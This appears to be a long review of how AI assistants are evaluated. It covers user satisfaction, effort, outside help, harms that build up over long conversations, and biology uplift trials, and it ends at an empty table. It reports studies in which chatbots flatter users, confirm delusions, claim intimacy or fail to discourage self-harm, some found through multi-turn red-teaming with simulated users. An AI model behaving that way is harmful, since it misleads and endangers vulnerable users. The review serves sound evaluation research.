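Reading the user's next message should be more informative than counting retries. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) gives rules for judging satisfaction from programmers' prompts. "Perfect, now can you add comments to that function?" counts as satisfied, while a complaint that the assistant forgot a case counts as unsatisfied. If someone pastes in a new error message without comment, the labeller marks satisfaction as impossible to judge, unless the assistant's last suggestion clearly caused the error. The rules also count an apology from the assistant as evidence that the user was unhappy, which is risky because an assistant may apologise when it has done nothing wrong.

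Labels like these come from outsiders to the conversation. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (Saito, Numaya and colleagues, 2026) instead used 107 English conversations in which ChatGPT users had marked the replies that dissatisfied them, and tested whether software could detect that dissatisfaction from the text. Of 824 user messages, 17.8% followed such a reply.

Each detector's score was its precision, the share of flagged messages that followed a dissatisfying reply, averaged over stricter and looser settings. Random flagging would score 17.8%. The best detectors reached about 33%, so on average about two-thirds of their flags were wrong.

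A small trained model did only slightly better with the user's next message alone (33.1%) than with the assistant's reply alone (32.0%). GPT-5.1 scored higher when it saw the user's message, but still reached only about 26%.

Some of the examples show why the task is hard. One user asked for an Instagram bio, received one and typed "SHORTER". Another asked for "10 more" unusual uses for a brick, got them and typed "5 more". Both had marked the reply as dissatisfying, though many readers would take "5 more" as a sign of interest. A Japanese user told the assistant it had misidentified the television programme they meant, but did not mark the reply as dissatisfying.

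Comparing a message with the user's previous one helped some detectors in English, because an abrupt change of style can be a clue. It did not give the same advantage in Polish, Spanish or Japanese. Saito and colleagues had 6 to 26 conversations in each of these languages, so they can't tell whether people complain differently in them or the samples were too small.

None of these methods can help when the user sends no further message. Visible complaints also depend on the kind of work. In WildChat, Potts and Sudhof found that visible failure was most strongly associated with software development, where users can often tell that something is broken. Creative writing was more closely associated with replies that missed the user's goal without the user or the assistant mentioning it. A complaint count could therefore make an assistant look worse at programming than at fiction even if it failed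 equally often at both.

### Effort without corrections

A user can also work hard without correcting anything. In *Precision Proactivity*, Lepine, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave 34 finance professionals up to ten hours to value a fictional tyre manufacturer with help from GPT-4o. The professionals' messages averaged 34 words and the model's replies 404. Experts then graded the reports on 101 subtasks.

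The study uses a distinction from educational psychology between *intrinsic load*, the mental work that a task requires, and *extraneous load*, the additional work of dealing with information that is badly organised, badly timed or irrelevant. Lepine and colleagues estimated extraneous load from the transcripts rather than asking participants how strained they felt. They compared the subtasks that the user raised with those that the reply addressed. If someone asks about forecasting cash flow and the reply discusses how to choose comparable companies, the estimated load goes up.

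People did better on subtasks where more of the model's text ended up in their report. But an increase of one standard deviation in extraneous load was associated with a drop in quality of about half a point on a scale from 0 to 5, roughly three times the drop for intrinsic load. Of the habits the study examined, moving to a subtask the user had not raised had the strongest link with poor work. The drop in quality was about 0.6 points for less experienced participants and 0.2 for the others, though the second figure was not statistically significant.

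These correlations could exist even if the replies do no harm, because a participant who finds a subtask confusing may ask muddled questions, get muddled replies and earn a low grade. The transcripts give some support for this explanation, since disorganised messages from users tended to precede disorganised replies, while the reverse effect was close to zero. An experiment could settle the question by randomly assigning people to an assistant that keeps to the current subtask or one that brings up others.

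Models newer than GPT-4o still give long, wandering replies. When Potts and Sudhof reran old WildChat prompts, the share of replies labelled as delivering too much rose from 17.2% with the original models to 27.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.6. User Correction would miss this burden unless the user complained about it. The token cost used by Imai and colleagues would reflect a reply's length, but not whether it had changed the subject.

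### Which measure for which decision

Someone choosing a model should start with the result, measured after as many turns as their users are willing to take. On UserSWE's tasks, that means Claude Fable 5.1 for people who want to send one message and GPT-6-Astra for people who will send eight. They can then use effort to choose between models with similar results. Testers should report effort, including time and money, next to the result so that buyers can decide how much an extra turn matters to them.

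To learn where users spend effort, a team improving an interface can read a sample of corrections, sort them by cause and look for replies that raise new subtasks. The overall retry rate is a poor target, because a team could lower it by making a design harder to change. Asking a random sample of users about the reply they have just received would give better evidence of satisfaction than guessing from their next message. Before adopting a change, the team should randomly assign users to the old or new version and check that the results have not got worse.

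Estimating an assistant's value requires measuring both result and effort, and comparing them with those of people who work without it. Effort should include all the time a person spends, including checking and repairs outside the chat. Code survival rates can show how much of an agent's work people kept, but not how much effort it took them to get it. Users' impressions can't replace measured time either. In METR's first trial, as Imai and colleagues note, developers believed that AI had made them 20% faster when it had slowed them down.

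Satisfaction is the right measure when success depends on the user's taste. No verifier can determine whether the museum memo sounds the way the manager wants. Her satisfaction is a much less reliable measure of whether the budget figures are right, since she was ready to accept the draft until the finance officer noticed the missing $6,000.

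## Colleagues, search engines and other tools used alongside the assistant

The finance officer who noticed the missing $6,000 does not appear in the museum manager's chat. The transcript contains only a message with a new salary figure, which the manager could also have typed after searching the web or showing the draft to a second assistant. If she had given up after her fourth message and written the memo by hand, the chat would have stopped there.

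### Behaviour outside the chat

Thirteen of the 24 behaviours that Anthropic associates with skilful use of AI happen outside the chat. Anthropic derived the 24 behaviours from *The AI Fluency Framework* (Dakan and Feller, 2025), which groups the skills under four headings. *Delegation* is deciding what to hand to AI and which tool to use, *description* is explaining what you want, *discernment* is judging what you get, and *diligence* is taking responsibility for the finished work.

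People do much of their delegation before the first message, when they compare tools and decide which parts of the job to do themselves. Checking facts, testing a product before release and telling readers that AI helped to make it are forms of diligence, much of which happens after the last message. Anthropic also mentions considering the consequences of sharing AI-generated work. It calls the unobserved behaviours "arguably some of the most consequential" and plans to study them with qualitative methods.

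Even the 11 observable behaviours are only partly visible. One of them is checking facts, which a user may do by comparing a claim with what they already know, without typing anything.

### Asking users what happened

Asking users is one way to fill the gaps. In ThoughtTrace, participants spent up to ten minutes on each of two tasks they chose, privately noting their thoughts as they worked. Jin and colleagues found about 1,000 instances of dissatisfaction in the notes and 450 in the messages from the same conversations.

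An LLM judge rated how well users' messages covered their reactions to the previous reply, on a scale from 1 (no overlap) to 5 (full coverage). The average was 2.00. Three leading models from early 2026 tried to infer the reactions from the conversation, including the user's next message where there was one. Their guesses averaged 2.54 out of 5 for similarity to the users' own notes on their reactions, so testers can't rely on a model to reconstruct what users thought.

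Jin and colleagues warn that expecting to write a note may sharpen or polarise a person's reasoning. Some participants may have found faults they would otherwise have ignored. The notes also record thoughts rather than actions, and a ten-minute task leaves little time to consult a colleague or try out the result.

*MonitrLLM* (Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues, 2026) instead collected users' accounts after the conversation. Its browser extension lets users donate a ChatGPT conversation along with its purpose, a comment on how it went and a satisfaction rating from 1 to 5. In a two-week pilot, 26 students submitted 206 reports, of which the researchers could analyse 194. They counted a conversation as a failure only if the student's comment or rating indicated that the goal had not been met.

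By that definition, 45 conversations (23%) failed, although the average satisfaction rating was 4.19. Failed conversations averaged 6.11 user turns (median 4), compared with 3.12 for successful ones (median 2). The failure rate was 30% for conversations with follow-up messages and 12% for those without.

Of the conversations with follow-ups, 70% succeeded, although Ojewale and colleagues interpret long conversations as a sign of difficulty. Harder tasks probably take more turns and fail more often, so the counts don't show that sending another message makes failure more likely. Students also chose which conversations to report, so the failure rate for all their conversations could be higher or lower than 23%.

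The comments are more informative about how people gave up. One student wrote, "too much work to continue troubleshooting so I stopped". Another thought the model's code was needlessly complicated and wrote the code by hand. A third switched to a different programming language. In a conversation with 16 follow-ups, a student rated the help 4 out of 5 but commented that about 10% of it was inaccurate, which nobody could have learned from the transcript.

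The form doesn't ask about other people or tools, so students mention them only if they choose to. Groups that adopt MonitrLLM can change the questions and could easily add one about what else the person used and what difference it made.

### Separating a colleague's contribution from the assistant's

A user can report that a colleague helped, but not how good the work would have been without that help. To find out, researchers have to vary access to a colleague as well as to the assistant. Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues (*The Cybernetic Teammate*, 2025) did this at Procter & Gamble, a consumer goods company.

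Between May and July 2024, professionals from the company each spent a day developing ideas for real problems in their own business units. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in a pair, and with or without an assistant based on GPT-4. Each pair worked together online and had one person from research and development and one from the commercial side.

The published version of *The Cybernetic Teammate* covers 791 people: 154 working alone without AI, 155 working alone with AI, 115 pairs without AI and 126 pairs with AI. Expert evaluators rated the proposals' quality from 1 to 10 without knowing which group each came from. The table shows how many standard deviations each group's average was above that of people working alone without AI. A gain of 0.373 standard deviations corresponds to a rating about 9.6% higher.

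| | Without AI | With AI | Gain from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 0 | 0.373 | 0.373 |
| In a pair | 0.245 | 0.392 | 0.147 |
| Gain from a colleague | 0.245 | 0.019 | |

Because the experiment included all four groups, comparing results within a row shows the effect of the assistant, and comparing results within a column shows the effect of a colleague. If it had compared only individuals without AI and pairs with AI, nobody could tell whether the colleague or the assistant had produced the gain of 0.392.

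The design also tests whether the two kinds of help overlap. If they did not, a pair with AI should have gained 0.618 (0.245 + 0.373), but the actual gain was 0.226 lower. Dell'Acqua and colleagues conclude that AI can substitute for some of what a colleague provides. They attribute roughly 60% of the gain from AI for people working alone to this substitution, but describe the estimate as indicative.

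The evidence for overlap is weaker than the averages suggest. Calculated from the published standard errors, the 95% confidence interval for the shortfall of 0.226 runs from a shortfall of about 0.55 to a surplus of about 0.10. The gain from giving AI to a pair was not statistically significant either (p = 0.242).

Working with a colleague may also have effects that average quality doesn't capture. Among people working alone without AI, 5.8% of proposals ranked in the top tenth of all submissions. The rate was 1.9 percentage points higher for people alone with AI and 9.2 points higher for pairs with AI, though the difference between those two groups could be due to chance (p = 0.061). Participants also wrote five ideas and chose one to develop. Pairs without AI picked their best idea about half the time, compared with about 37% in the groups with AI.

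However, a pair uses twice as much working time as one person. Two people working separately with AI would produce two proposals, each about as good on average as the pair's one.

The participants mostly did not know each other, and they were inventing new products, a task where an assistant can supply a lot of general expertise. An assistant could not have supplied the museum's pension figure. A colleague with information the assistant lacks may help someone already using AI by much more than 0.019 standard deviations. Procter & Gamble also gave money to the Harvard institute involved and employed some of the researchers.

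### Asking the assistant instead of a colleague

An assistant may also change how often people ask colleagues for help. In *AI-Induced Social Erosion*, Chow, Deng and colleagues (2026) gave 248 knowledge workers short descriptions of work situations that varied in whether and how the person used AI. Participants rated how likely they would be to ask a colleague for help in each situation. Across 2,444 ratings, they rated themselves less likely to ask when the work involved AI, especially for brainstorming. They rated themselves more likely to ask when colleagues could see the AI use in a shared workspace than when colleagues could not see it.

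The study measured what people said they would do in imagined situations, not whether they asked anyone or whether their work suffered. In two other studies, software developers describe similar changes in their own work. A developer in *A Preliminary Study on the Impact of AI in the Creativity* (2026) describes asking AI rather than colleagues for advice, and working mostly alone as a result. Panelists in *What do professional software developers need to know to succeed* (2025) report spending less time communicating with others, since AI can explain code and find out who wrote it. That paper also suggests that people could benefit by saving their conversations for more meaningful questions.

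These accounts can't establish how common the change is, but they point to a risk that trials could miss. If the museum manager had asked the assistant to check her draft instead of showing it to the finance officer, the memo would probably still have left out the pension contributions. A trial in which a colleague reviews everyone's work would not detect this harm, because it puts back the check that the assistant had replaced.

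### Several people with one assistant

Sometimes colleagues and the assistant are in the same conversation. A participant in *A Preliminary Study on the Impact of AI in the Creativity* describes group discussions in which someone opens a ChatGPT chat to see what it suggests. Anthropic describes its teams using Claude Tag, an assistant that works in shared Slack channels, where it can follow a discussion, decide when to join in and post its results for everyone to see. Anthropic gives examples such as data analysis and finding the cause of bugs, but these don't measure how much the teams gain.

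A shared channel can preserve some of what a private chat leaves out. If the finance officer posted the pension figure there, a researcher would know where it came from. But the usual measures are harder to apply in a shared channel. A message after the assistant's reply may be meant for a colleague, and one person may be satisfied with a draft that another rejects. Testers would need to record who wrote each message and whom it addressed, and decide whose satisfaction counts. In the Procter & Gamble experiment, one member of each pair submitted a joint proposal, so the researchers could score the pair as a unit. Joint scoring works for a shared result but can't show which member did most of the work.

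### How outside help can change a conclusion

Suppose one assistant leaves a wrong figure in 30 of 100 memos and another in 10. If a colleague catches 80% of the mistakes, 6 of the first assistant's memos and 2 of the second's are still wrong. The gap shrinks from 20 memos to 4 because the colleague has corrected 24 memos from the first assistant and only 8 from the second. A tester who scores only the finished memos will underestimate both the difference between the assistants and the extra work for the colleague.

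The first assistant still looks worse in this example, but outside help can also reverse the ranking. If the first assistant's mistakes are obvious and the second's are subtle, the colleague might catch 27 of the first's 30 but only 2 of the second's 10. The finished work would then contain 3 wrong memos from the first assistant and 8 from the second.

The Procter & Gamble results suggest that working with a colleague can greatly reduce the measured uplift from an assistant. The assistant added 0.373 standard deviations for people working alone but 0.147 for pairs. If a company whose staff already work together relied on a trial of people working alone, it might therefore expect more than twice the benefit it would get. Because the confidence interval is wide, the result is a reason to test the assistant under the company's usual working conditions, but not a basis for correcting other trials.

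### Banning, allowing or recording outside help

Banning outside help shows what a person can do with only the assistant. This suits an exam, or a job where nobody else is available. But the ban may be hard to enforce, since about 80% of the Procter & Gamble participants who worked alone already had access to ChatGPT at work.

Allowing outside help gives a more realistic comparison, as in the medical trial, where the control group could use any source they liked. But the result then depends on what help people have, including colleagues who ask an assistant themselves. Unless the researchers record outside help, they can't tell whether a small uplift means that the assistant was poor or that the control group had good alternatives.

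Researchers can allow outside help and record it. Software can log searches and the use of other assistants on a work computer, while participants keep notes on conversations with colleagues. Participants should note whom they asked, what changed as a result and how long it took, including the colleague's time. The museum manager might write that the finance officer spent ten minutes on the draft and added $6,000 to the salary line.

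Researchers can also compare the final product with the chat. In the Procter & Gamble study, they calculated the share of sentences in each proposal that closely matched the assistant's text. Many participants kept more than 75%, while some kept none. This share alone doesn't measure the assistant's contribution, because someone who kept no sentences may still have taken the main idea from the assistant, and someone who kept most of them may have checked every claim.

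People who have to write down every question may ask fewer of them. Researchers could check for this by asking a random subset of each group for only a brief account at the end. They shouldn't estimate the value of a colleague's help by comparing people who asked for it with people who did not, because people are more likely to ask when the work is going badly.

If a study is meant to inform a decision about adopting an assistant, the best default is to let participants in every group use the help they normally have, and to record what they use. If the organisation also wants to know whether the assistant could replace a colleague's review, the researchers should randomly assign access to that review as well. Banning other help makes sense only if the assistant's eventual users will have no other people or tools to consult.

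## Do harms to users build up over a long exchange?

Besides producing a faulty memo or program, an assistant can harm the people who use it. They may stop checking their own reasoning, come to depend on a chatbot for company, or leave a conversation with a false belief about a colleague. Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Interactive Evaluations for Interaction Harms in Human-AI Systems*, call these *interaction harms* and argue that overreliance, manipulation and unhealthy attachment develop through repeated interaction, so testers who judge one reply at a time will miss them.

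Some of these harms are *compositional*, meaning that each reply is harmless but the repetition is not. Praise for one of the museum manager's drafts has little effect, but if the assistant praises every draft for months, she may stop showing them to the finance officer. Other harms are *emergent*, meaning that the behaviour appears only after several turns. Ibrahim and colleagues cite tests in which models' claims to have feelings, or a relationship with the user, appeared disproportionately late in the conversation. They also object that most tests measure only what the model writes. Only a study of users can show whether a model's friendliness made anyone dependent.

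The opposing view is that tests of single replies catch most harmful tendencies and are much cheaper to run. A model that flatters people in its tenth reply will probably flatter some of them in its first, and a tester can check thousands of first replies without anyone playing the user. Ibrahim and colleagues partly agree. They write that once experiments with people have linked a behaviour to a harm, testers can look for that behaviour with cheap static tests.

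### Three kinds of growth, and one illusion

Harm could grow with use because the model drifts. In that case, the model would give a worse reply to the same message from the same person late in a conversation than at the start. To detect drift, a tester has to keep the user's message fixed and change what comes before it.

The user may also change. Someone who began with a vague suspicion may be certain of a plot 50 turns later, and their messages may then be harder to answer well. Researchers can look for this change in real conversations, although these show only what people typed.

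Small effects may add up over weeks, even if no single conversation looks alarming. To measure this, researchers have to assign people at random to different kinds of use and follow them over time.

Harmful replies can also be more common in long conversations even if harm doesn't build up within any of them, because distressed users may talk longer. Suppose an assistant gives a harmful reply to 2% of messages from distressed users and 0.1% of messages from everyone else, however long the conversation has lasted. If distressed users write 5% of the messages in short conversations and 40% of those in long ones, the rate of harmful replies will be about 0.2% in short conversations and 0.9% in long ones, roughly a fourfold difference.

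### Simulated conversations that go wrong

OpenAI acknowledged drift in an August 2025 post called *Helping people when they need it most*. The post said that ChatGPT's safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training could degrade as a conversation grew. For example, ChatGPT might correctly refer someone to a suicide hotline when they first mentioned intent, but give an answer that broke its safeguards after many messages. The admission is credible because OpenAI can see its own traffic, but the post did not say how often these failures happened.

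Several teams have looked for such failures with simulated users. In *MHSafeEval* (Lee, Achananuparp et al., 2026), a simulated client talked to a model acting as a counsellor for up to ten turns. An LLM judge rated the harm in each conversation from 1 to 5, and a rating of 2 or more counted as a failure. If the counsellor did not fail, the system revised the client's approach and tried again, up to five times. The eight models failed in 91% to almost 100% of cases. Without the multi-turn interaction, the failure rate fell from 91.6% to 14.5% for Llama 3.1 and from 98.0% to 16.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

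These figures come from a search for the worst conversation the system could produce, and a client with ten messages has more chances to provoke a failure than a client with one. They show that some failures need more than one message, but they can't show how often ordinary conversations fail in the same way. The threshold for failure is also low. In one example rated 2, a client says that colleagues are deliberately leaving them out of meetings. The counsellor acknowledges that exclusion hurts and gently suggests there may be other explanations. Many people would call that reasonable counselling, and the example comes from one of the categories on which human annotators agreed least.

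In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) simulated users who each had one of five vulnerabilities, such as depression or psychosis, and one of six aims, such as getting a belief confirmed. Nine chatbots held a total of 810 conversations with them, each up to ten turns long, and a judge scored every reply from 1 to 10 for concerning behaviour.

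The scores rose as the conversations went on, most steeply for users with mania or psychosis. Some conversations stayed safe throughout, some got worse gradually, some went wrong after the first turn and stayed that way, and some recovered. Part of the average rise comes from the study's design, because the simulated user planned its messages to cause a failure and ended the conversation once it judged that one had occurred.

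A second experiment in the same study avoids this problem. Weilnhammer and colleagues took conversations in which a reply had scored at least 7 and continued each one twice, once with the original reply and once with a safer one. Later replies were less concerning after the safer version, and the difference was still detectable five turns later. Both versions had the same user and the same history, so a difference between users can't explain the result. One bad reply evidently makes further bad replies more likely, at least when a language model plays the user. *AI Psychosis* (2026) reports that the amplification of delusional language was much weaker when the chatbot adapted its replies to how delusional the user currently sounded.

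Drift can also endanger people other than the user. *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions* (Guo, Xu and Ritter, 2026) studies *harm amplification*, in which an assistant enables a malicious user to do more damage than they could alone. GPT-5 mini had a harm score of zero when a simulated user stated the whole aim in one message, and 14.4% when the user pursued it over several turns. The two versions differ in what each message asks for as well as in the number of turns, so the increase doesn't measure drift alone.

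### What pressure does to a reply

The largest of these simulations, *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026), turned 26 sources, mostly existing benchmarks, into 809 checks on how a model treats people. Some checks look for good behaviour, such as encouraging a student to reason independently, and others for harmful behaviour, such as discouraging contact with friends. Ten models each had six conversations per check, three with a simulated teenager and three with a simulated adult, making 48,540 conversations of up to six turns. The models showed the good behaviour in 68.7% of the relevant conversations and avoided the harmful behaviour in 53.1%.

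The transcripts show how a model can abandon a sound approach when a user presses it. In one, a user had to choose between a stable but dull job and a better one in an expensive city, far from family and friends. GPT-5.6 Terra began with questions and a way to compare the options. When the user grew frustrated and demanded an answer, the model wrote "Turn down this offer." The user challenged this, and the model admitted that it had sounded too certain. A tester who read only the first or last reply would have missed the overconfident answer.

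In another conversation, a user complained that their sister had offered unwanted advice instead of listening. Gemini 3.7 Flash at first distinguished its replies from human understanding, but after the user pressed the comparison, it described itself as a "more responsive outlet than a flawed human conversation".

These are clear cases of a model changing course, but the 53.1% does not measure drift, because the judge gives one verdict on each whole conversation. The figure would be the same whether the failures came in the first turn or the sixth. The scenarios also apply deliberate pressure, and Archiwaranguprok and colleagues warn against reading the failure rates as estimates of how often such behaviour occurs in ordinary use. They add that six turns can't capture slow processes such as dependency or the loss of skills.

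### The same message with a longer history

The best test of drift so far uses real conversations. For *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) collected chat logs from 18 people who reported delusions or other psychological harm connected with their chatbot use. The researchers gave each model a conversation up to one of the user's messages, and a judge scored the model's reply for behaviours such as endorsing a delusion or declaring romantic feelings. For the next message they returned to the original transcript, so that every model replied to the same text.

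In the main test, each conversation excerpt contained at most 20 messages. Adding 350 earlier messages from the conversation raised the rate at which the model failed to discourage self-harm, after a user had expressed suicidal thoughts, from 30.0% to 41.1%. The user's latest message was the same in both versions, so the increase can't come from distressed users writing more alarming messages late in a conversation.

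Moore and colleagues estimate that 100 more messages raised relationship-building behaviour by about 6 percentage points and delusional behaviour by about 4, and made models about 4 points less likely to discourage harm. These estimates control for how often earlier replies had shown the same kind of behaviour. Flattery and active help with harm did not clearly change.

This is good evidence that a troubled history can make a model's next reply worse. It is weaker evidence that length alone does so, because the extra messages came from the same troubled conversations. A long conversation about spreadsheets might have no such effect. In the TurnWise experiments, placing a few related exchanges before a complete request only slightly lowered the quality of the answer. Replacing the troubled history with 350 messages from an ordinary user's history would separate the effect of length from that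 of content. Some of the users' messages also had fewer than 350 messages before them, so the two rates may not cover exactly the same messages.

DelusionEval also shows how easily the choice of conversations can raise the amount of harm researchers find. Moore and colleagues chose passages in which the original chatbot had behaved badly, and GPT-4o had written about 64% of those replies. The original replies showed delusional behaviour 86.2% of the time, compared with 50.3% when GPT-4o answered the same messages again. A study that only collected bad conversations could not have measured this difference. Moore and colleagues expected a fall because they had selected the worst passages, but they also suggest that the original chatbot may have had a memory of earlier chats or other instructions that their test left out.

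### Do first replies predict later ones?

The best evidence for the cheaper tests comes from Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *EUDAIMONIA*. With advice from psychologists and others, they wrote a code of conduct under which a chatbot should be open about not being human and should not manufacture intimacy or prolong a conversation for its own sake. They took 969 opening messages from WildChat, rewrote two-thirds of them to make violations easier to observe, and checked the first replies of 26 models. Grok 4.7 had the lowest violation rate, 13.8% of checks, while Grok 3, released 19 months earlier, had the highest, 67.3%.

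To see whether these results held later in a conversation, the study tested 16 models on 229 real conversations of two to five turns. In each one, ChatGPT's first reply had followed the code and a later reply had broken it. Violation rates were higher than on opening messages. GPT-6 Astra's rate was 24.0%, up from 19.2%, and Grok 4.7's was 20.1%.

That rise doesn't show that the models' behaviour got worse, because in the longer conversations a model failed a check if any of its replies broke the rule. If Grok 4.7 had an independent 13.8% chance of breaking a rule in each reply, it would do so at least once in two replies about 26% of the time, more than the 20.1% observed. This calculation is rough because replies in the same conversation are not independent and the two sets of messages differ. Testers who want to detect drift should report how often replies break the rule at each turn.

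The 15 models tested on both opening messages and longer conversations ranked similarly in each (Spearman's correlation was 0.73), and the two best models kept their places. A company that only wanted to rule out the worst models could therefore have skipped the longer test. However, it would have misjudged Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.6, which ranked fifth and sixth on opening messages but 11th and 14th in the longer conversations, mainly because they used more flattery and more artificially human speech.

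A correlation from conversations of at most five turns is also weak evidence about conversations of several hundred. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) mentions earlier work in which models differed in how they behaved as context accumulated, although that work covered only five models. Moore and colleagues found that very long histories made evaluation much more expensive and could not be reliably anonymised, so they did not publish that part of their data.

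### Signs of change in the user

Tests of a model's replies can't show how those replies affect the people who read them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of such effects in 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. They define a person as *situationally disempowered* to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values.

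A person's values are rarely clear from a transcript, so the study mostly measures *disempowerment potential*, the risk that a conversation will disempower the user. One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and another rated the rest from none to severe. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's.

| Kind of potential | Moderate | Severe | Usual course of the conversation |
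|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The assistant validates questionable beliefs | The assistant confirms delusions or makes up information | Escalates |
| Value judgement distortion | The user regularly asks the assistant to decide what is right | The user systematically hands over moral judgement | Stable |
| Action distortion | The user delegates some significant decisions | The user delegates many decisions in different areas of life | Mostly stable |

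Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, reality distortion, occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases daily. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in fewer than 1% of those about software.

Sometimes users' own words suggested that the harm had already happened. In 0.048% of conversations, people appeared to have adopted a false belief and acted on it, for example by confronting supposed conspirators or ending a relationship. In another 0.018%, they had typically sent a message the assistant had drafted and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Sharma and colleagues regard these rates as lower bounds, because people may never notice the harm or never return to report it. Users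 also rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm more favorably than average, so satisfaction scores would have been a misleading measure of harm.

The last column of the table shows that the claim that harm builds up within a conversation fits reality distortion well, but the other two kinds much less well. In reality distortion, users typically sought confirmation, got it and built on it, so the false picture grew. In the other two kinds, people mostly kept coming back with similar questions, such as whether they were in the wrong or what to text next, and the severity stayed about the same.

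Even for reality distortion, the evidence of escalation is indirect. A model grouped 7,200 of these conversations and wrote summaries, and another step classified the summaries as escalating or stable. The researchers did not score the conversations turn by turn. They also included only conversations that had reached a moderate or severe level. A conversation that ends with a delusion about government surveillance probably began with something milder, so a sample selected this way will tend to show escalation. It leaves out conversations that started the same way but calmed down.

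The study also gives some reason to think the confound matters. About one conversation in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability in the user, such as an acute crisis, and disempowerment potential was more common when users were more vulnerable. One summary of people in severe crisis describes conversations of 30 to more than 200 exchanges. The long conversations may have harmed these people, or they may have talked for so long because they were already in trouble. Sharma and colleagues could not follow anyone from one conversation to the next, so their data can't show which came first.

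### Trials that last for weeks

A randomised trial can settle whether harms build up over a long exchange, provided the researchers randomise the right variable. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) from MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned participants to text or one of two voices, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic.

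At first, people who spoke to the chatbot seemed less lonely and less dependent on it than people who typed, but this advantage shrank among heavy users. People assigned personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those who chose their own topics, but also less emotionally dependent. In every group, people who spent more time with the chatbot tended to be lonelier and more dependent, and to socialise less.

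Only that last finding seems to show harm building up, and randomisation doesn't support it. The researchers randomly assigned the voice and the topic, but participants decided how long to talk. Loneliness may have made people talk more. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether four weeks of use made people lonelier than they would otherwise have been.

Four weeks may also be too short to detect a small effect that adds up. Suppose a chatbot moved its users' opinion of a policy by 0.1 points a week on a 100-point scale. The shift would be 0.4 points after four weeks and about 5 points after a year. If opinions had a standard deviation of 25 points, a trial would need roughly 60,000 people in each group to detect the first shift by the usual statistical standards, but fewer than 400 to detect the second. A short trial that finds no effect therefore doesn't rule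 out a larger one over a longer period, though small effects may not keep adding up at the same rate.

### How to tell growth from selection

The evidence that harms build up is strongest for drift in conversations that are already troubled. DelusionEval keeps the user's message fixed, and the experiment with safer replies keeps the whole earlier conversation fixed, so neither result can come from troubled users talking longer. There are alarming cases of changes in users, but no suitable comparison group. The four-week trial did not assign people to different amounts of use, so it can't show whether small effects add up.

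Companies could learn more by having a chatbot suggest a new chat to a random half of its users after 50 turns. A new chat removes the model's history but leaves the person in the same state of mind. If the replies improved immediately, drift probably caused the earlier poor ones. If people kept writing equally troubled messages and getting equally poor replies, the length of the old chat was probably not the problem. The chatbot's memory of past conversations would have to be off in both groups so that the old history didn't carry over. The analysis should include people who ignored the suggestion, since they may be the most attached.

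To study whether harms build up, researchers could assign people different daily time limits and compare them by assigned limit rather than by the time they spent. They would need to measure loneliness or dependence before and after the trial. Deliberately exposing vulnerable people to harmful replies would be unethical, so these trials should test protective changes, such as a time limit or a safer model, against the existing product.

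Until such results exist, the length of a test should depend on how people use the product. Testing first replies is a reasonable screen for an assistant that mostly answers short questions. A company whose users talk to a chatbot for hours about their private lives should also test it with long conversation histories, starting with how it responds to someone who mentions suicide.

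## Does repeated help let novices do dangerous work?

An assistant could also harm people who never use it, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon. Developers have tested for this partly with exam questions. METR notes that by early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. But a model that can answer an expert's questions may still be of little use to someone without training.

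Exam scores can overstate the risk because exams don't test manual skill and because experts write the questions, using the right terms and including the relevant details. A novice has to work out what to ask, notice when an answer is wrong, and persist for days when experiments fail. In the medical trial, people often left out symptoms that the models needed, and a laboratory novice may also not know which details matter.

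These tests can also understate the risk, because the model usually gets only one attempt at each question. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that a real user could question several models for hours and keep refining a plan.

### What an uplift trial measures

An *uplift trial* of hazardous skills usually compares a control arm that has internet access with a treatment arm that also has one or more models. The primary outcome might be completing a whole series of tasks, and secondary outcomes might include success at single tasks, time taken and number of attempts.

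Suppose each arm has 100 people, and 60 succeed with the model and 40 without it. The uplift is 20 percentage points. Researchers in this field often report the *risk ratio* instead, which is the success rate with the model divided by the rate without it, here 1.5. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.1 to 2.0, so the model almost certainly helped.

If the task is so hard that only 6 people succeed with the model and 4 without it, the risk ratio is still 1.5, but the confidence interval runs from about 0.4 to 5.2. The model might have more than halved people's chances of success or multiplied them by five. Two more successes in the control arm would have erased the difference. Trials of dangerous work often have this problem because few novices complete every stage.

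### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience had 39 four-hour sessions to complete five tasks. The tasks used low-risk materials and together modelled the work of making a virus from a known genetic sequence.

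All participants first had four hours of training in using language models. The researchers then randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone, with AI search summaries blocked. Participants worked independently, without protocols or technical guidance from staff. The models ran without safety classifiers (programs that block dangerous exchanges), so the trial measured what the models could contribute rather than what the public would get from them.

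The primary outcome was success at all three core tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. The figures for the individual tasks come from *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial.

| Task | Internet and models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
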